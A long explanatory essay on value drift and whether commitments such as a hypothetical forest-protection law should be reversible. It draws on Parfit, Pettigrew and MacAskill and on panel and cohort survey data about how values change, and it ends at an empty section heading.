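# Value drift and reversible commitments: what to do when later people may not share our values

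## What value drift is and which commitments it threatens

Value drift is change over time in what a person, group or civilisation values for its own sake. Philosophers call these values terminal, and contrast them with instrumental values, which people hold because they serve some further end. A hiker may value a path instrumentally, because it leads to a view, and value the view terminally. Some writers use "value drift" only for changes they regret, but the neutral sense is more useful because people usually disagree about whether a given change was a loss.

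Over roughly the past century, some values have lost importance, while others have gained it or changed in meaning. In *Future value change*, the philosopher of technology Jeroen Hopster (2022) gives examples of each. Chastity has lost much of its moral importance in the Western world since the sexual revolution of the 1960s. Birth outside marriage was a grave moral matter in England until the early twentieth century and is arguably not a moral matter there at all today. People began to clearly state and widely endorse sustainability as a value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. The meaning of privacy has shifted from the physical to the informational.

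All this is a practical problem for anyone who wants to settle something for longer than they will be around to defend it.

### A forest and the law that protects it

Suppose that a generation, the founders, passes an ordinary law against logging in an old forest, which they value for its own sake and want to stand for centuries. Any later legislature can repeal the law by a simple majority, and any later legislature can pass it again. But if the forest is felled, a later government that regrets it can replant the site but can't get the old forest back, because the trees and much of what lived in and under them were several hundred years old.

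A reversible commitment is a law, ban, treaty, endowment or promise that later actors can undo without excessive difficulty. An irreversible act is one whose effects no later actor can undo, and the standard example is destroying a species. Reversibility is a matter of degree, since a treaty with heavy penalties for leaving is harder to undo than a statute, and a constitutional clause may be harder still.

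A generation that wanted the forest gone could fell it in a few seasons, and a later change in values would not bring it back. The founders cannot make the forest safe for good, because it survives only if people keep leaving it standing, including people the founders will never meet. Value drift therefore mostly threatens commitments to keep refraining from something or to keep paying for something, such as bans, protected areas, endowments and promises of support. It does not threaten what people have already finished and cannot undo.

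### Changes that only look like drift

Sixty years after the founders pass the law, a legislature repeals it and the loggers move in. Have values drifted? The vote alone cannot settle it, and a toy calculation makes the difficulty plain. Let *v* stand for how much the legislators value the living forest for its own sake, *p* for the chance they give it of surviving the century if the law stays, and *t* for what the timber is worth to them. They keep the law as long as *p* × *v* is greater than *t*. Say the founders had *v* = 100, *p* = 0.8 and *t* = 50, so that 80 stood against 50. Any one of these changes is then enough for repeal:

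- The new legislators care half as much about old forests. *v* falls to 50, and 40 stands against 50. This is value drift.
- They care as much as the founders did, but foresters report a beetle that will probably kill the trees whatever anyone does. *p* falls to 0.4, and again 40 stands against 50. A factual belief has changed.
- A war destroys a quarter of the country's houses, and the timber is now worth 90. The legislators value forests and shelter exactly as the founders did. Their circumstances have changed.
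- Nobody changes their mind about anything, but power passes to a faction that had always put *v* at 50.

An outsider sees a repeal in all four cases. A commenter on *The EA movement's values are drifting*, a post about effective altruism (a movement of people who try to work out how to help others as much as possible), made the general point that nobody can separate agents' values from their subjective probabilities by watching their behaviour, even if the agents are ideally rational.

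The four cases are very different for the founders. Faced with the beetle or the ruined houses, they would have voted for repeal themselves, so a repealable law served them well. The faction gives them a real grievance, but it is about who gets to decide, and persuading the public to love forests more would not address it. Only in the first case has society come to care less about the forest while the facts and circumstances stayed the same.

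People disagree about how much of recorded moral change belongs in that first case. *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* (Rachels and Rachels, 2019) begins with Darius, the king of ancient Persia, who found that the Greeks burned their dead fathers and the Callatians ate theirs. Despite these very different customs, both peoples may have been trying to honour their dead fathers. Lecture notes on the same chapter, *Rachels, Ch 2*, use beef-eating to show that an apparent clash of values can be a disagreement about facts. If one group refuses beef because it believes that a cow may carry a grandmother's soul, its neighbours who eat beef may care just as much about grandmothers.

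Changing circumstances can have a similar effect. The post *Predicting Future Morality* reports the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that they explain the moral shifts of the last few centuries better than progress in moral reasoning does. Its example is the contraceptive pill, which arrived some time before the new sexual morality. On that account, part of the decline of chastity is not drift, because people had valued chastity partly as a way to avoid unwanted births, and the pill gave them another way.

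Attitudes to marriage between cousins vary across times and places, but it is not clear that any terminal value has changed. A commenter under Holden Karnofsky's essay *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time* notes that intolerance of such marriages has grown over the past century or so, and in the United States the pattern suggests that this comes from beliefs, probably exaggerated, about the genetic risk. Ignorance of genetics seems unlikely to explain the extent to which Muslim societies still accept these marriages. Strong family bonds may matter more where people find it hard to trust strangers. Beliefs and circumstances therefore each explain some of the difference in attitudes.

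This explanation does not cover every case, so the founders cannot simply trust their successors to want what they would have wanted. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, criticises the popular practice of blaming false moral beliefs on ignorance of non-moral facts. The post *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* likewise holds that many disagreements about value do not reduce to disagreements about fact. A change of circumstance can also become drift over time. If a housing shortage makes logging normal for forty years, children will grow up who have never thought of an old forest as anything but timber.

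### One person and many generations

A person's values can drift within their own lifetime, sometimes without any decision to change them. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits to count their steps. John and Shelley refused to go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided to rank steps above such things.

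Still, John and Shelley are around to notice the change. They can remember what they used to like about holidays, and a friend can complain to them. When values change between generations, there may be nobody who has held both the old values and the new ones. A society's values can change completely within a lifetime without anyone changing their mind, if the old die holding one set of values and the young grow up with another.

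This affects how far anyone should defer to the later view. Another commenter on *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time* argues that people can usually trust their future selves, who will probably have reflected more and seen more, unless something like brainwashing has happened. The commenter doesn't extend this trust to whole societies, where an idea may spread because it sounds good and feels good to believe, whether or not it helps anyone flourish. That seems largely right, though the two cases are less distinct than they look. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) considers people who never die, and suspects that over long enough periods morality should treat the later stages of one person as a different person. The passage of time and the loss of continuity may matter more than whether anybody has died, and a law meant to last for centuries involves a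 lot of both.

### The case against reversibility

The founders' worry does not depend on anything special about forests. In general form it runs:

1. Later people's terminal values may differ from those of the people who make a commitment.
2. The difference may be a loss.
3. A reversible commitment lasts only while later people agree to keep it.
4. So, where the loss matters, reversibility is a weakness.

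Hardly anyone will deny that values may change. Moral revolutions have happened before, so it is plausible that they will happen again, as John Danaher and Jeroen Hopster argue in *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions* (2022). Forecasting a particular change requires more. Hopster asks for positive evidence, such as a mechanism that could produce the change or a precedent for it. He borrows from Danaher the example of a world in which the pleasure of scratching one's knees is the only recognised good. We can't strictly rule that world out, but we shouldn't plan for it. It is much more realistic that a public could stop caring about old forests, since many societies have cleared theirs and seen nothing to mourn.

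The second step requires some standard by which a change can be a loss, but it doesn't require moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. MacAskill points out that someone who rejects objective moral facts can still worry that the future will go against their values, or against the values they would hold after careful reflection.

The apparent record of moral progress does not rule out a loss either. The commenter who distrusts whole societies makes this point in *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time* with a graph of random walks, paths in which every step goes in an arbitrary direction. The distance between such a path and its last point tends to shrink towards the end, simply because the path ends there. People looking back from that last point would see history moving towards their own views, even though nothing had guided it. The commenter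 claims only that the past would look like progress whether or not morals change at random.

Step three follows almost directly from the definition of a reversible commitment, but it slightly overstates the danger. Repealing a law takes effort, so a statute protecting a forest can last for decades without any real support because nobody has tried to repeal it. A commitment can also fall while most people still believe in it, as the faction example showed.

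The conclusion is strongest where a lapse in a commitment can cause permanent loss. If a city ends free entry to its museum and restores it ten years later, visitors only have to pay for tickets in the meantime. But if a country repeals its forest law for ten years, the forest may be gone by the time the law is restored. Since any later legislature could repeal the law, even a small yearly chance of repeal adds up.

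### The case for it

The opposing argument has the same shape:

1. The people who make a commitment may be in error about what matters.
2. Later people may see the error.
3. A reversible commitment lets later people correct it.
4. So, where the error matters, reversibility is a strength.

Suppose the founders wanted the forest kept as uninhabited wilderness, and their law drove out a people who had lived there for generations. The founders knew about these people but gave their claims almost no weight. A century later, the legislature gives those claims great weight and wants to rewrite the law. The founders would have called this drift, and probably a loss. Someone judging only by the founders' values could not distinguish this legislature from one that had simply stopped caring about the forest.

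MacAskill leans to this side. He thinks that committing today to one vision of the future "would be a great mistake", given how much people may still learn. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from the same series, he proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, such as twenty years, unless people decide to renew them. He finds the idea most compelling where people do not yet have the wisdom to choose well, such as in deciding how to use resources in space.

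Hopster reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point, the prospect of harmful value change, which the founders also fear. He advises engineers to make designs adaptable to limit the damage. The same premise can evidently support either firmness or flexibility. Danaher and Hopster identify eight responses to the prospect of future moral revolutions and endorse none. Which response fits depends on how certain the change is and on further assumptions about ethics.

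Both arguments can be sound about the same law, partly because "keeping the choice open" can mean two things. A law that nobody could repeal would preserve the forest but take the choice away from later legislatures. An ordinary law leaves each legislature free to choose until one chooses felling, and after that nobody has a choice about the forest again. An appeal to openness does not settle the matter until someone says whether the law or the forest should stay open, and for whom.

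### What the founders have to decide

Before the founders choose how firmly to protect the forest, they need to know whose values the law is meant to serve, since they may disagree among themselves and some may have voted for it with tourism in mind. They also need to estimate how quickly values will change. A law that will probably lose its support in twenty years needs different treatment from one that might lose it in five hundred, and past cases of societies undoing moral gains offer some guide to which kind this is. Finally, they need to ask whether the change they fear would be a loss, and by what standard other than their own current preferences.

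Only then can they estimate how much later knowledge would be worth if the decision stays open, and when the danger of leaving it open outweighs that benefit. If the answer favours a firm commitment, they must still ask whether one generation has any right to bind the next and, if so, which means to use. These range from an ordinary statute to entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law. A more drastic option is to fix the values themselves so that no later generation wants to fell the forest. The last question is whether anyone could bring about such a value lock-in, and whether anyone should want to.

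## Whose values are to be kept: differing and changing motives

The founders passed the forest law together, but they wanted different things from it. Suppose their legislature has a hundred seats and four groups. The naturalists love the old forest for its own sake. The townspeople want it to keep their drinking water clean, the hoteliers want the visitors it brings, and the sawyers would rather have the timber. If the forest were cut down, each group would get an equal share of the proceeds, worth 20 million crowns. The table shows the most each group would pay, in millions of crowns, to keep the forest standing.

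| Group | Seats | Reason for the law | Before the dam | After the dam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalists | 30 | The forest itself | 90 | 90 |
| Townspeople | 25 | Clean water | 40 | 0 |
| Hoteliers | 20 | Visitors | 30 | 0 |
| Sawyers | 25 | None | 0 | 0 |

The law passes by 75 votes to 25. Forty years later the government dams the next valley. The new lake supplies the town with water and draws away the hoteliers' visitors, who like sailing as much as walking. The townspeople and the hoteliers now have no benefit to weigh against their 20 million, and the law is repealed by 70 votes to 30, although nobody's terminal values have changed.

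Whether the law has failed depends on whose values the founders wanted it to keep. The townspeople and hoteliers got what they wanted from it for as long as they wanted it. Only the naturalists have lost anything. If the founders had made the law unrepealable on behalf of all 75 seats, they would have held the townspeople and hoteliers, who had 45 of those seats, to something they wanted only as a means to other ends.

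The same coalition can also hide real drift. Suppose that nobody builds the dam, but twenty of the naturalists' seats pass to people who value the forest only for its timber. The law survives by 55 votes to 45, although the naturalists, who valued the forest for itself, have lost two thirds of their seats. The founders would learn more by asking the members of each group, before the first vote, whether they would still want the law if the forest were of no use to them.

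### Agreement about means

People can value the same goods without agreeing on what ultimately matters, even though appeals to "human values" suggest they already do. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse grant that people with very different outlooks value health, wealth and autonomy, but these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters will pay for a hospital, and so will someone who thinks what matters is people getting what they want.

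MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this agreement to break down as people run out of useful things to provide and technology lets them pursue their final aims more exactly. The first person's ideal life may come to resemble undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wants, while the second person may think such a life is getting worse.

Even while people agree that something is worth having, those who want it as a means tend to want less of it than those who want it for its own sake. If Alice loves owning books and Bob only wants to be well read, Alice will probably end up with far more books, including some she never opens. Likewise, the townspeople would keep enough forest to clean the water and might sell the rest.

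People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that present agreement is weak evidence of agreement after much more thought. Similarly, two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart.

That comparison works best if there are no moral truths for reflection to find, because if there are, people who start with very different values might come to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse also set a very demanding standard, a future close to the best possible, and think small disagreements could lose most of its value. A forest law needs much less agreement. Two people can support it all their lives without agreeing on why the forest matters, provided that nothing like the dam removes one of their reasons.

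### Conformity, self-interest and conscience

People sometimes support a law for reasons that have little to do with their values. Those who express very unusual moral views risk disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US federal government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a divine revelation against polygamy, and the Church prohibited it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

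Here the practice changed under pressure and sincere belief seems to have followed, though a century of other changes in American life may have helped. The founders should therefore not dismiss supporters who are merely going along with their neighbours, because their grandchildren may come to love the forest. But until then, a change of fashion could turn these same supporters against the law.

Self-interest is another common motive, and it might weaken as people grow richer. People tend to satisfy their wants for themselves before their wants for the world, so very rich successors might spend freely on old forests. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this argument seriously but find little support for it in how today's rich behave. They put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or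 roughly 6% of that income.

Conscientious people differ in their motives too. Philosophers say someone wants to do good *de re* if they want a particular thing that happens to be good, and *de dicto* if they want to do whatever is good. Suppose Alice is devoted to helping the poor, and then learns that something else would be better. Her motive was de re if she would carry on as before, and at least partly de dicto if she would switch.

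The naturalists may be divided in this way without knowing it. Suppose 18 of them want this forest left alone as an end in itself, and the other 12 want it left alone because they believe that is how to do right by nature. They vote together until ecologists discover that several rare species will die out unless somebody thins the old trees. The 12 now want to amend the law and the 18 don't. The 12 had good reason all along to let people who might know more change the law, but the 18 had much less, because such a discovery would not change what they wanted.

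In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the second sort of motive as uncommon. They think it more accurate to say that people like a number of things and want more of them. When politicians choose advisers, they pick people who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. This view is an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits how most people talk about the causes they support.

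### Bargains between people who disagree

After the dam, the naturalists can still save the forest even though they have lost the argument. Felling would bring them 20, and the standing forest is worth 90 to them, so they can spend up to 70 on saving it and be no worse off than if it were felled. If they offer to put 30 into the town's schools in return for the townspeople's votes, the townspeople will prefer that to their 20 from the timber, and the law will survive by 55 votes to 45. The hoteliers would accept the same offer, but their 20 seats would only bring the naturalists to a tie.

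This is a case of moral trade, an exchange in which at least one side acts to make the world better by its own standards. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in such trades than in general agreement, because trade can work even if only a small minority holds the right view and wants to act on it. They consider minorities as small as one person in a million.

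Trade works best between people who care about different things. Two groups who worship different gods in the same way may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Naturalists who want the forest kept empty might find it harder to bargain with people who want to hold ceremonies there than with the townspeople, who no longer mind what happens to it.

The minority must also have something to offer. If the naturalists loved the forest just as much but could raise only 15 million, the townspeople would take the timber. A minority cannot bargain for something that the majority has banned outright. And if only a few people hold power, the right view may have no supporters among them.

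Threats are a more serious danger. Suppose timber prices collapse and felling the trees would lose the townspeople money. They could still threaten to vote for felling unless the naturalists pay. If the naturalists refuse and the townspeople carry out the threat, everyone is worse off. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the gains from trade, at least on views that give bad outcomes more weight than good ones. They admit they have not studied the problem closely.

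Both sides must also keep the bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligent AI could make contracts that nobody can break. Without some way to enforce the bargain, the townspeople's successors could take the schools and repeal the law anyway, so the bargain is itself a reversible commitment. And if the naturalists' grandchildren stop caring about the forest, nobody will offer another trade to protect it.

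### The young Russian and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me," and asks her to think of him as no longer existing if he loses them. She promises to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke the document, and in middle age he does ask.

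Normally a person who has received a promise can release the other party from it. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells the troops to ignore any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold, but the middle-aged Russian is lucid. Parfit argues that his wife can think herself still bound only if she thinks she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, whom her husband has replaced.

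Parfit holds that what matters in survival is psychological continuity over time and direct psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. These connections come in degrees and usually weaken over the decades, so talk of a person's earlier and later selves can be more than a figure of speech.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this reasoning undermines the young man's plan as well. If the older self is too distinct from the younger one to release the wife from her promise, the younger self is also too distinct to give away the older one's inheritance. The wife has changed too, probably over some twenty years, so her promise may bind her less. The husband still has many of his old memories and traits, which should leave him some right to release her. Beck thinks it is "anybody's guess" whether these considerations cancel out.

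The first objection seems the strongest. The story makes it easy to side with the young man because his ideals are generous and his older self is greedy. If a young landowner had arranged to keep the peasants off his estates for good, then in middle age begged his wife to let him give them the land, few readers would want her to refuse. The fact that a person has changed cannot alone show whether the earlier or later self should prevail.

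### Weighing past, present and future values

Perhaps neither self has to prevail. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as something like a committee, whose members are that person's selves at different times. The present self makes the decision on behalf of them all. It uses its own beliefs about what will happen, but takes a weighted average of how much the various selves value each outcome. In symbols, the value of an option *a* is

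*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × [α₁*U*₁(*s*) + α₂*U*₂(*s*) + …]

where *P*(*s*) is the probability the present self gives to an outcome *s* if it chooses *a*, *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on are the values that the different selves put on that outcome, and the α's are the selves' weights, which add up to 1.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She knows that police work tends to make people value conformity more. By her present values, the police job is worth 3 and the conservation job 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value that job at 10, but if she takes the conservation job, she will still value it at 5. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self weight α and her future self weight 1 − α, the police job scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job scores 5 whatever the weights. She should therefore join the police if α is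 less than 5/7, or about 0.71.

Much therefore depends on the weight given to each self. Equal weights reward people for adapting their values to their circumstances, even though they look fair. Suppose that an activist can either make an oppressive society somewhat better or learn to like it as it is. Her past, present and future selves would each value the better society at 4. Her past and present selves value the existing society at 2, but her future self could learn to value it at 9. With equal weights, reforming the society scores 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 and learning to like it scores 2 + 2 + 9 = 13. Pettigrew calls some conclusions of this kind monstrous.

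Pettigrew suggests instead that a self may count for more the more closely it is connected to the present one, such as by shared memories or similar values. Fernando, another of his characters, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he expects to want the money for his children by the time he retires. Pettigrew concludes that he should sign, because the older Fernando's values are so different from his present ones that they get less weight. The older Fernando can't override the younger one just by wanting the money more, since his weight falls as his values move further from the younger man's.

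In a post for OUPblog, the Oxford University Press blog, Pettigrew acknowledges that giving distant values less weight leads to a kind of parochialism. He imagines writing an unchangeable will on behalf of a later self whose politics he now abhors.

### From selves to generations

The founders need a way to give weight to their successors' values without simply deferring to them, and Pettigrew's method might seem to provide one. Parfit compares a person's future selves to future generations, since neither has a vote and present people can harm both. Some of Pettigrew's arguments also begin with separate people. He imagines a group, much like a series of legislatures, in which only one member at a time can make decisions and the role passes from one to the next. He thinks whoever holds the role ought to take the others' preferences into account.

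The weights are harder to justify between generations. Suppose the founders want the forest to stand for a thousand years, or about forty generations. With equal weights, their own values would count for one-fortieth of the total. If they set the weights by shared memories and experiences instead, distant successors will get almost no weight, because they will share none with the founders. Setting the weights by similarity of values would discount people because their values had drifted. For example, founders who drove the inhabitants out of a forest to make a wilderness would give very little weight to a later legislature that took the inhabitants' claims seriously.

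The averaging also needs a common scale. Aneri can at least try to compare how much she values a job now with how much she would value it later. It is much less clear what would make a founder's 90 for the forest equal to a 90 from someone born six centuries later.

The weights will also change, because each generation becomes the present one in its turn and may reasonably give its own values the most weight. Pettigrew accepts the same result within one person's life. He describes someone who pays a little in the morning to get a ticket for one musical rather than another, then changes their mind and pays again in the afternoon to switch. That person has wasted some money, but he denies that the change of preference was irrational. A legislature that repeals the forest law may be no more irrational than that person, but its successors can't undo the choice once the trees have been cut down.

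A better argument for giving the founders some say is that they made sacrifices. Pettigrew describes Roshni, whose late grandmother worked long hours and set aside her own interests to give the family an education. Roshni is nearly undecided about university and knows her grandmother wanted her to go. Pettigrew thinks her grandmother's wish may properly tip the balance. He generalises this into a Beneficiary Principle, which says that a person or group that has justly benefited from another's sacrifice ought to give some weight to the other's preferences. The claim is stronger when the sacrifice was larger and weaker when the beneficiary could not refuse the benefit.

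If the founders went without the timber money, their successors seem to owe some weight to their wishes. But Pettigrew wants to prevent people from buying influence with gifts, so he does not count an act as a sacrifice if its success would compensate the giver. On his account, the grandmother made a sacrifice if she wanted Roshni to be able to choose university, but not if she simply wanted her to go. By the same reasoning, the founders would have a claim on later people if they saved the forest so that those people could decide its fate, but not if they saved it so that those people would keep it.

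That is surely too strict, since a grandmother who hopes that Roshni will go to university is not getting something in return when Roshni goes. The successors should give the founders' wishes some weight, but only as one consideration among others. After several centuries of enjoying a forest that nobody asked them about, they may not need to give those wishes much.

### What people would want on reflection

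The founders might try to avoid these difficulties by appealing to idealised values, the ones a person or group would hold if they were better informed and had reflected more. The law would then serve those values rather than what the founders want now or what their successors want later. This would filter out factual mistakes and some thoughtless conformity.

But people can reflect in different ways. Suppose a founder believes three things: that it is wrong to fell the old forest for money, that it is fine to fell the young plantation next to it for money, and that there is no morally important difference between the two. She can't consistently keep all three beliefs, but giving up any one of them would resolve the conflict. If she gives up the first, she should drop the law protecting the forest. If she gives up the second, she should extend the law to the plantation. If she gives up the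 third, she can leave the law as it is.

Forethought calls such open choices "free parameters". People have to decide how much to trust their first intuitions against simpler theories, which arguments to accept, and how far reflection may take them from their original views. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if there are no moral facts to guide these choices, people have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so agreed that only total happiness matters, could still disagree about which experiences are best.

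Many people would not want to follow their idealised selves. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of ethical reflection, this person might conclude that a partner's interests deserve no special importance and that the money should go elsewhere. Few people would cancel the present if they learned this.

Critics also ask why anyone who doubts that there are moral facts should want to idealise their values. People shade a thermometer from the sun because the air has a temperature whatever the thermometer reads. But if things are valuable only because people value them, more careful values have no independent fact to match. The founders can answer that they care more about their considered views than their hasty ones. That preference is reasonable, but it is itself one of their values, and their successors may not share it.

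For some questions the method of reflection hardly matters. Once the townspeople learn about the lake, any sensible method will lead them to stop seeing their water as a reason to want the law. The founders who cleared people out of the forest are a harder case, because they already knew the facts. Imagining the lives of the people they drove out might make them ashamed of the law, while making their existing principles more consistent might make them surer of it. Before they can appeal to their idealised values, they have to decide which kind of reflection counts, and they can only decide that using the values they have now.

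## Estimating how fast values change

The founders could start with a survey to judge how long the forest law will keep its support. Suppose pollsters ask a new sample of adults every few years whether the old forest should stand even if nobody ever used it. If 60% agreed twenty years ago and 50% agree now, agreement has fallen by half a percentage point a year. At that rate, nobody would agree a century from now.

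Extrapolating the trend that far would be rash without knowing what caused the decline. Many adults may have changed their minds. Or perhaps nobody did, and the people who loved the forest have been dying while young people grow up indifferent to it.

Opinion can change a lot in a few decades. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) note in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* that over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, dropped the question.

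### Replacement and changes of mind

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart attributed much of the value change in rich countries to generational replacement. On this account, people form their basic values before adulthood and mostly keep them. Europeans who grew up with world wars and the Depression gave priority to order and stable prices. Those who grew up in the prosperity after 1945 cared more about free speech and having a say in government, and these priorities became more common as the older group died.

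Replacement can change a population's values only at a limited speed. If adult life lasts sixty years and the population is steady, newcomers replace about one adult in sixty each year. Suppose 70% of the adults who die wanted to keep the forest, compared with 40% of those who turn eighteen. Support then falls by 30/60, or half a percentage point a year, which is what the pollsters found. Even if every adult today supported the forest and no newcomer ever did, support would take thirty years to fall to half, unless adults also changed their minds, which can happen at any speed.

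If values change because younger people replace older ones, the founders can get decades of warning by asking eighteen-year-olds about their values. But young people may come to love old forests as they age, and then the gap between young and old doesn't predict a change in the population's values. Researchers distinguish age effects, which come with growing older, from period effects, which reach everyone at a certain date, and cohort effects, which people carry from the time when they grew up. Vaisey (2023) points out in *Cohorts and Cultural Change* that there are three effects to estimate but only two independent variables, since a person's age and the current date determine their birth year.

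Age plus year of birth equals the year of the survey, so a model in which support falls by half a point with each survey year makes exactly the same predictions as one in which it falls by half a point with each year of age and another half point with each later year of birth. More interviews won't show which model is right, so researchers have to add an assumption, usually about ageing.

With that caution, cohorts seem to matter more than periods. Vaisey and Lizardo (2016), in *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?*, analysed 164 questions from the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2014. Allowing for age, they found that an American's year of birth generally predicted their views better than the year of the interview did. The pattern was stronger for values and morality than for attitudes to legal and political institutions.

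Fiction shows a similar pattern. In *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) studied 10,830 works published between 1880 and 1999. Of the variation that time explains, they attributed 54.7% to the succession of cohorts. That is only slightly more than half, so writers may also have changed a good deal in response to their own times.

### Interviewing the same people again

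In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people more than once, so they can see who has changed. Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from three panels of the General Social Survey, which together ran from 2006 to 2014. Each panel followed a group of adults through three interviews over four years.

A changed answer is weak evidence of a changed mind, because people misread questions and answer on a whim. Kiley and Vaisey therefore looked for changes that last. If people have settled views and their answers only wobble, the first interview should predict the third as well as the second does. If people really change, the second should be the better guide. The model is

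expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

where α is a constant and β measures how predictable people's answers are. If the two earlier answers are equally informative, φ is 0.5, and it rises towards 1 as changes become more lasting.

For example, 2,259 people answered three times whether the law should allow abortion after rape. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If all 257 were fluctuating without any lasting change of view, about half, or 129, should have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

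That estimate is probably too low, because the 129 would also include some of the people who really changed. If 37 people had changed their minds for good and the other 220 were wobbling, half of them would have kept the new answer by chance, for a total of 37 + 110 = 147. Even so, 37 people are only 1.6% of the sample.

Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions. On most of the rest, they estimate that less than 1% of people made a lasting change over two years, and no more than 5% did on any question. Where the pace of change clearly differed by age, it was usually faster among people aged 30 or under. Gay rights were an exception to the general stability, with all six questions on the subject showing lasting change at a time when leading politicians were also changing their positions.

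*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied a different statistical model to the same questions and analysed each panel separately, giving 536 sets of answers. Settled views fitted better in 71% of these sets, lasting change fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

Four years is a short time, however. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) used 428 measures from six longer panels in five countries and found that adults do keep changing, though not by much. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) put the average change in Lersch's data at about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. At that pace, someone would move about a third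 of a standard deviation in fifty years if all the changes went the same way.

Edelmann and colleagues also combined these long panels with the General Social Survey, which gave them 609 questions. They set aside random fluctuation and asked how much of the remaining variation came from people changing during the survey. The median share was 9.4%, and the share tended to be very low for religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties. The other 90% includes the effects of everything that happened to people before their first interview, which for someone who joined at 60 covers most of an adult life. The result therefore does not mean that people form 90% of their values in childhood.

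### A shift that panels can miss

Kiley and Vaisey's φ depends on how people compare with one another. If everybody moves by the same amount, the change appears in α, not in φ. This may have misled them when they concluded that cohort replacement was the main reason Americans had come to favour legalising marijuana. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief change* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2025) reports that support rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later.

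Newcomers replace about a sixth of adults in ten years. Even if every adult who died had opposed legalisation and every newcomer favoured it, replacement would have raised support by only about 17 percentage points, so many people must have changed their minds.

It is harder to tell how many. Keskintürk and colleagues break the average change down as

average change = share who changed × how far they moved × net direction

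where net direction is the share of changers who moved up minus the share who moved down. Suppose that concern for the forest falls by 2 points on a 100-point scale. Perhaps a tenth of the population dropped by 20 points and nobody else moved. Or perhaps everyone moved by 20 points, 55% of them down and 45% up. The second population is far less settled, and the founders could be much less confident about where it will be in ten years. Since individual answers are unreliable, even a panel may leave both possibilities open.

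### Which way values move

Inglehart also predicted that economic development would turn people away from obedience to the group and towards self-expression and personal autonomy, which the political scientist Christian Welzel calls emancipative values. Both ideas have influenced work on the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and now covers about a hundred countries.

According to *Cultures and Persons*, an article on cultural differences, Welzel found that emancipative values had risen in almost all the nations sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. In a test across 49 nations, growing wealth and emancipative values seemed to reinforce each other. But many countries lacked data for the early years, so Welzel filled the gaps by extending their later trends backwards. This assumes that values changed at a steady rate, which the founders would want to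 check.

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) uses answers collected from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 to measure how widely countries' average answers were spread on each of 40 questions. The spread grew on 27 of them, including by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

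Some countries moved in opposite directions. In Australia, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the first survey there to 18% in the latest. In Pakistan, it rose from 32% to 49%. Emancipative values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, but held steady on average in Asia and Africa.

The founders should therefore give more weight to trends in their own country and its neighbours than to any worldwide trend. They should also expect trends to stop. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, nearly all the divergence happened in the first five rounds of the survey, up to about 2008.

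### Whether an answer reveals a value

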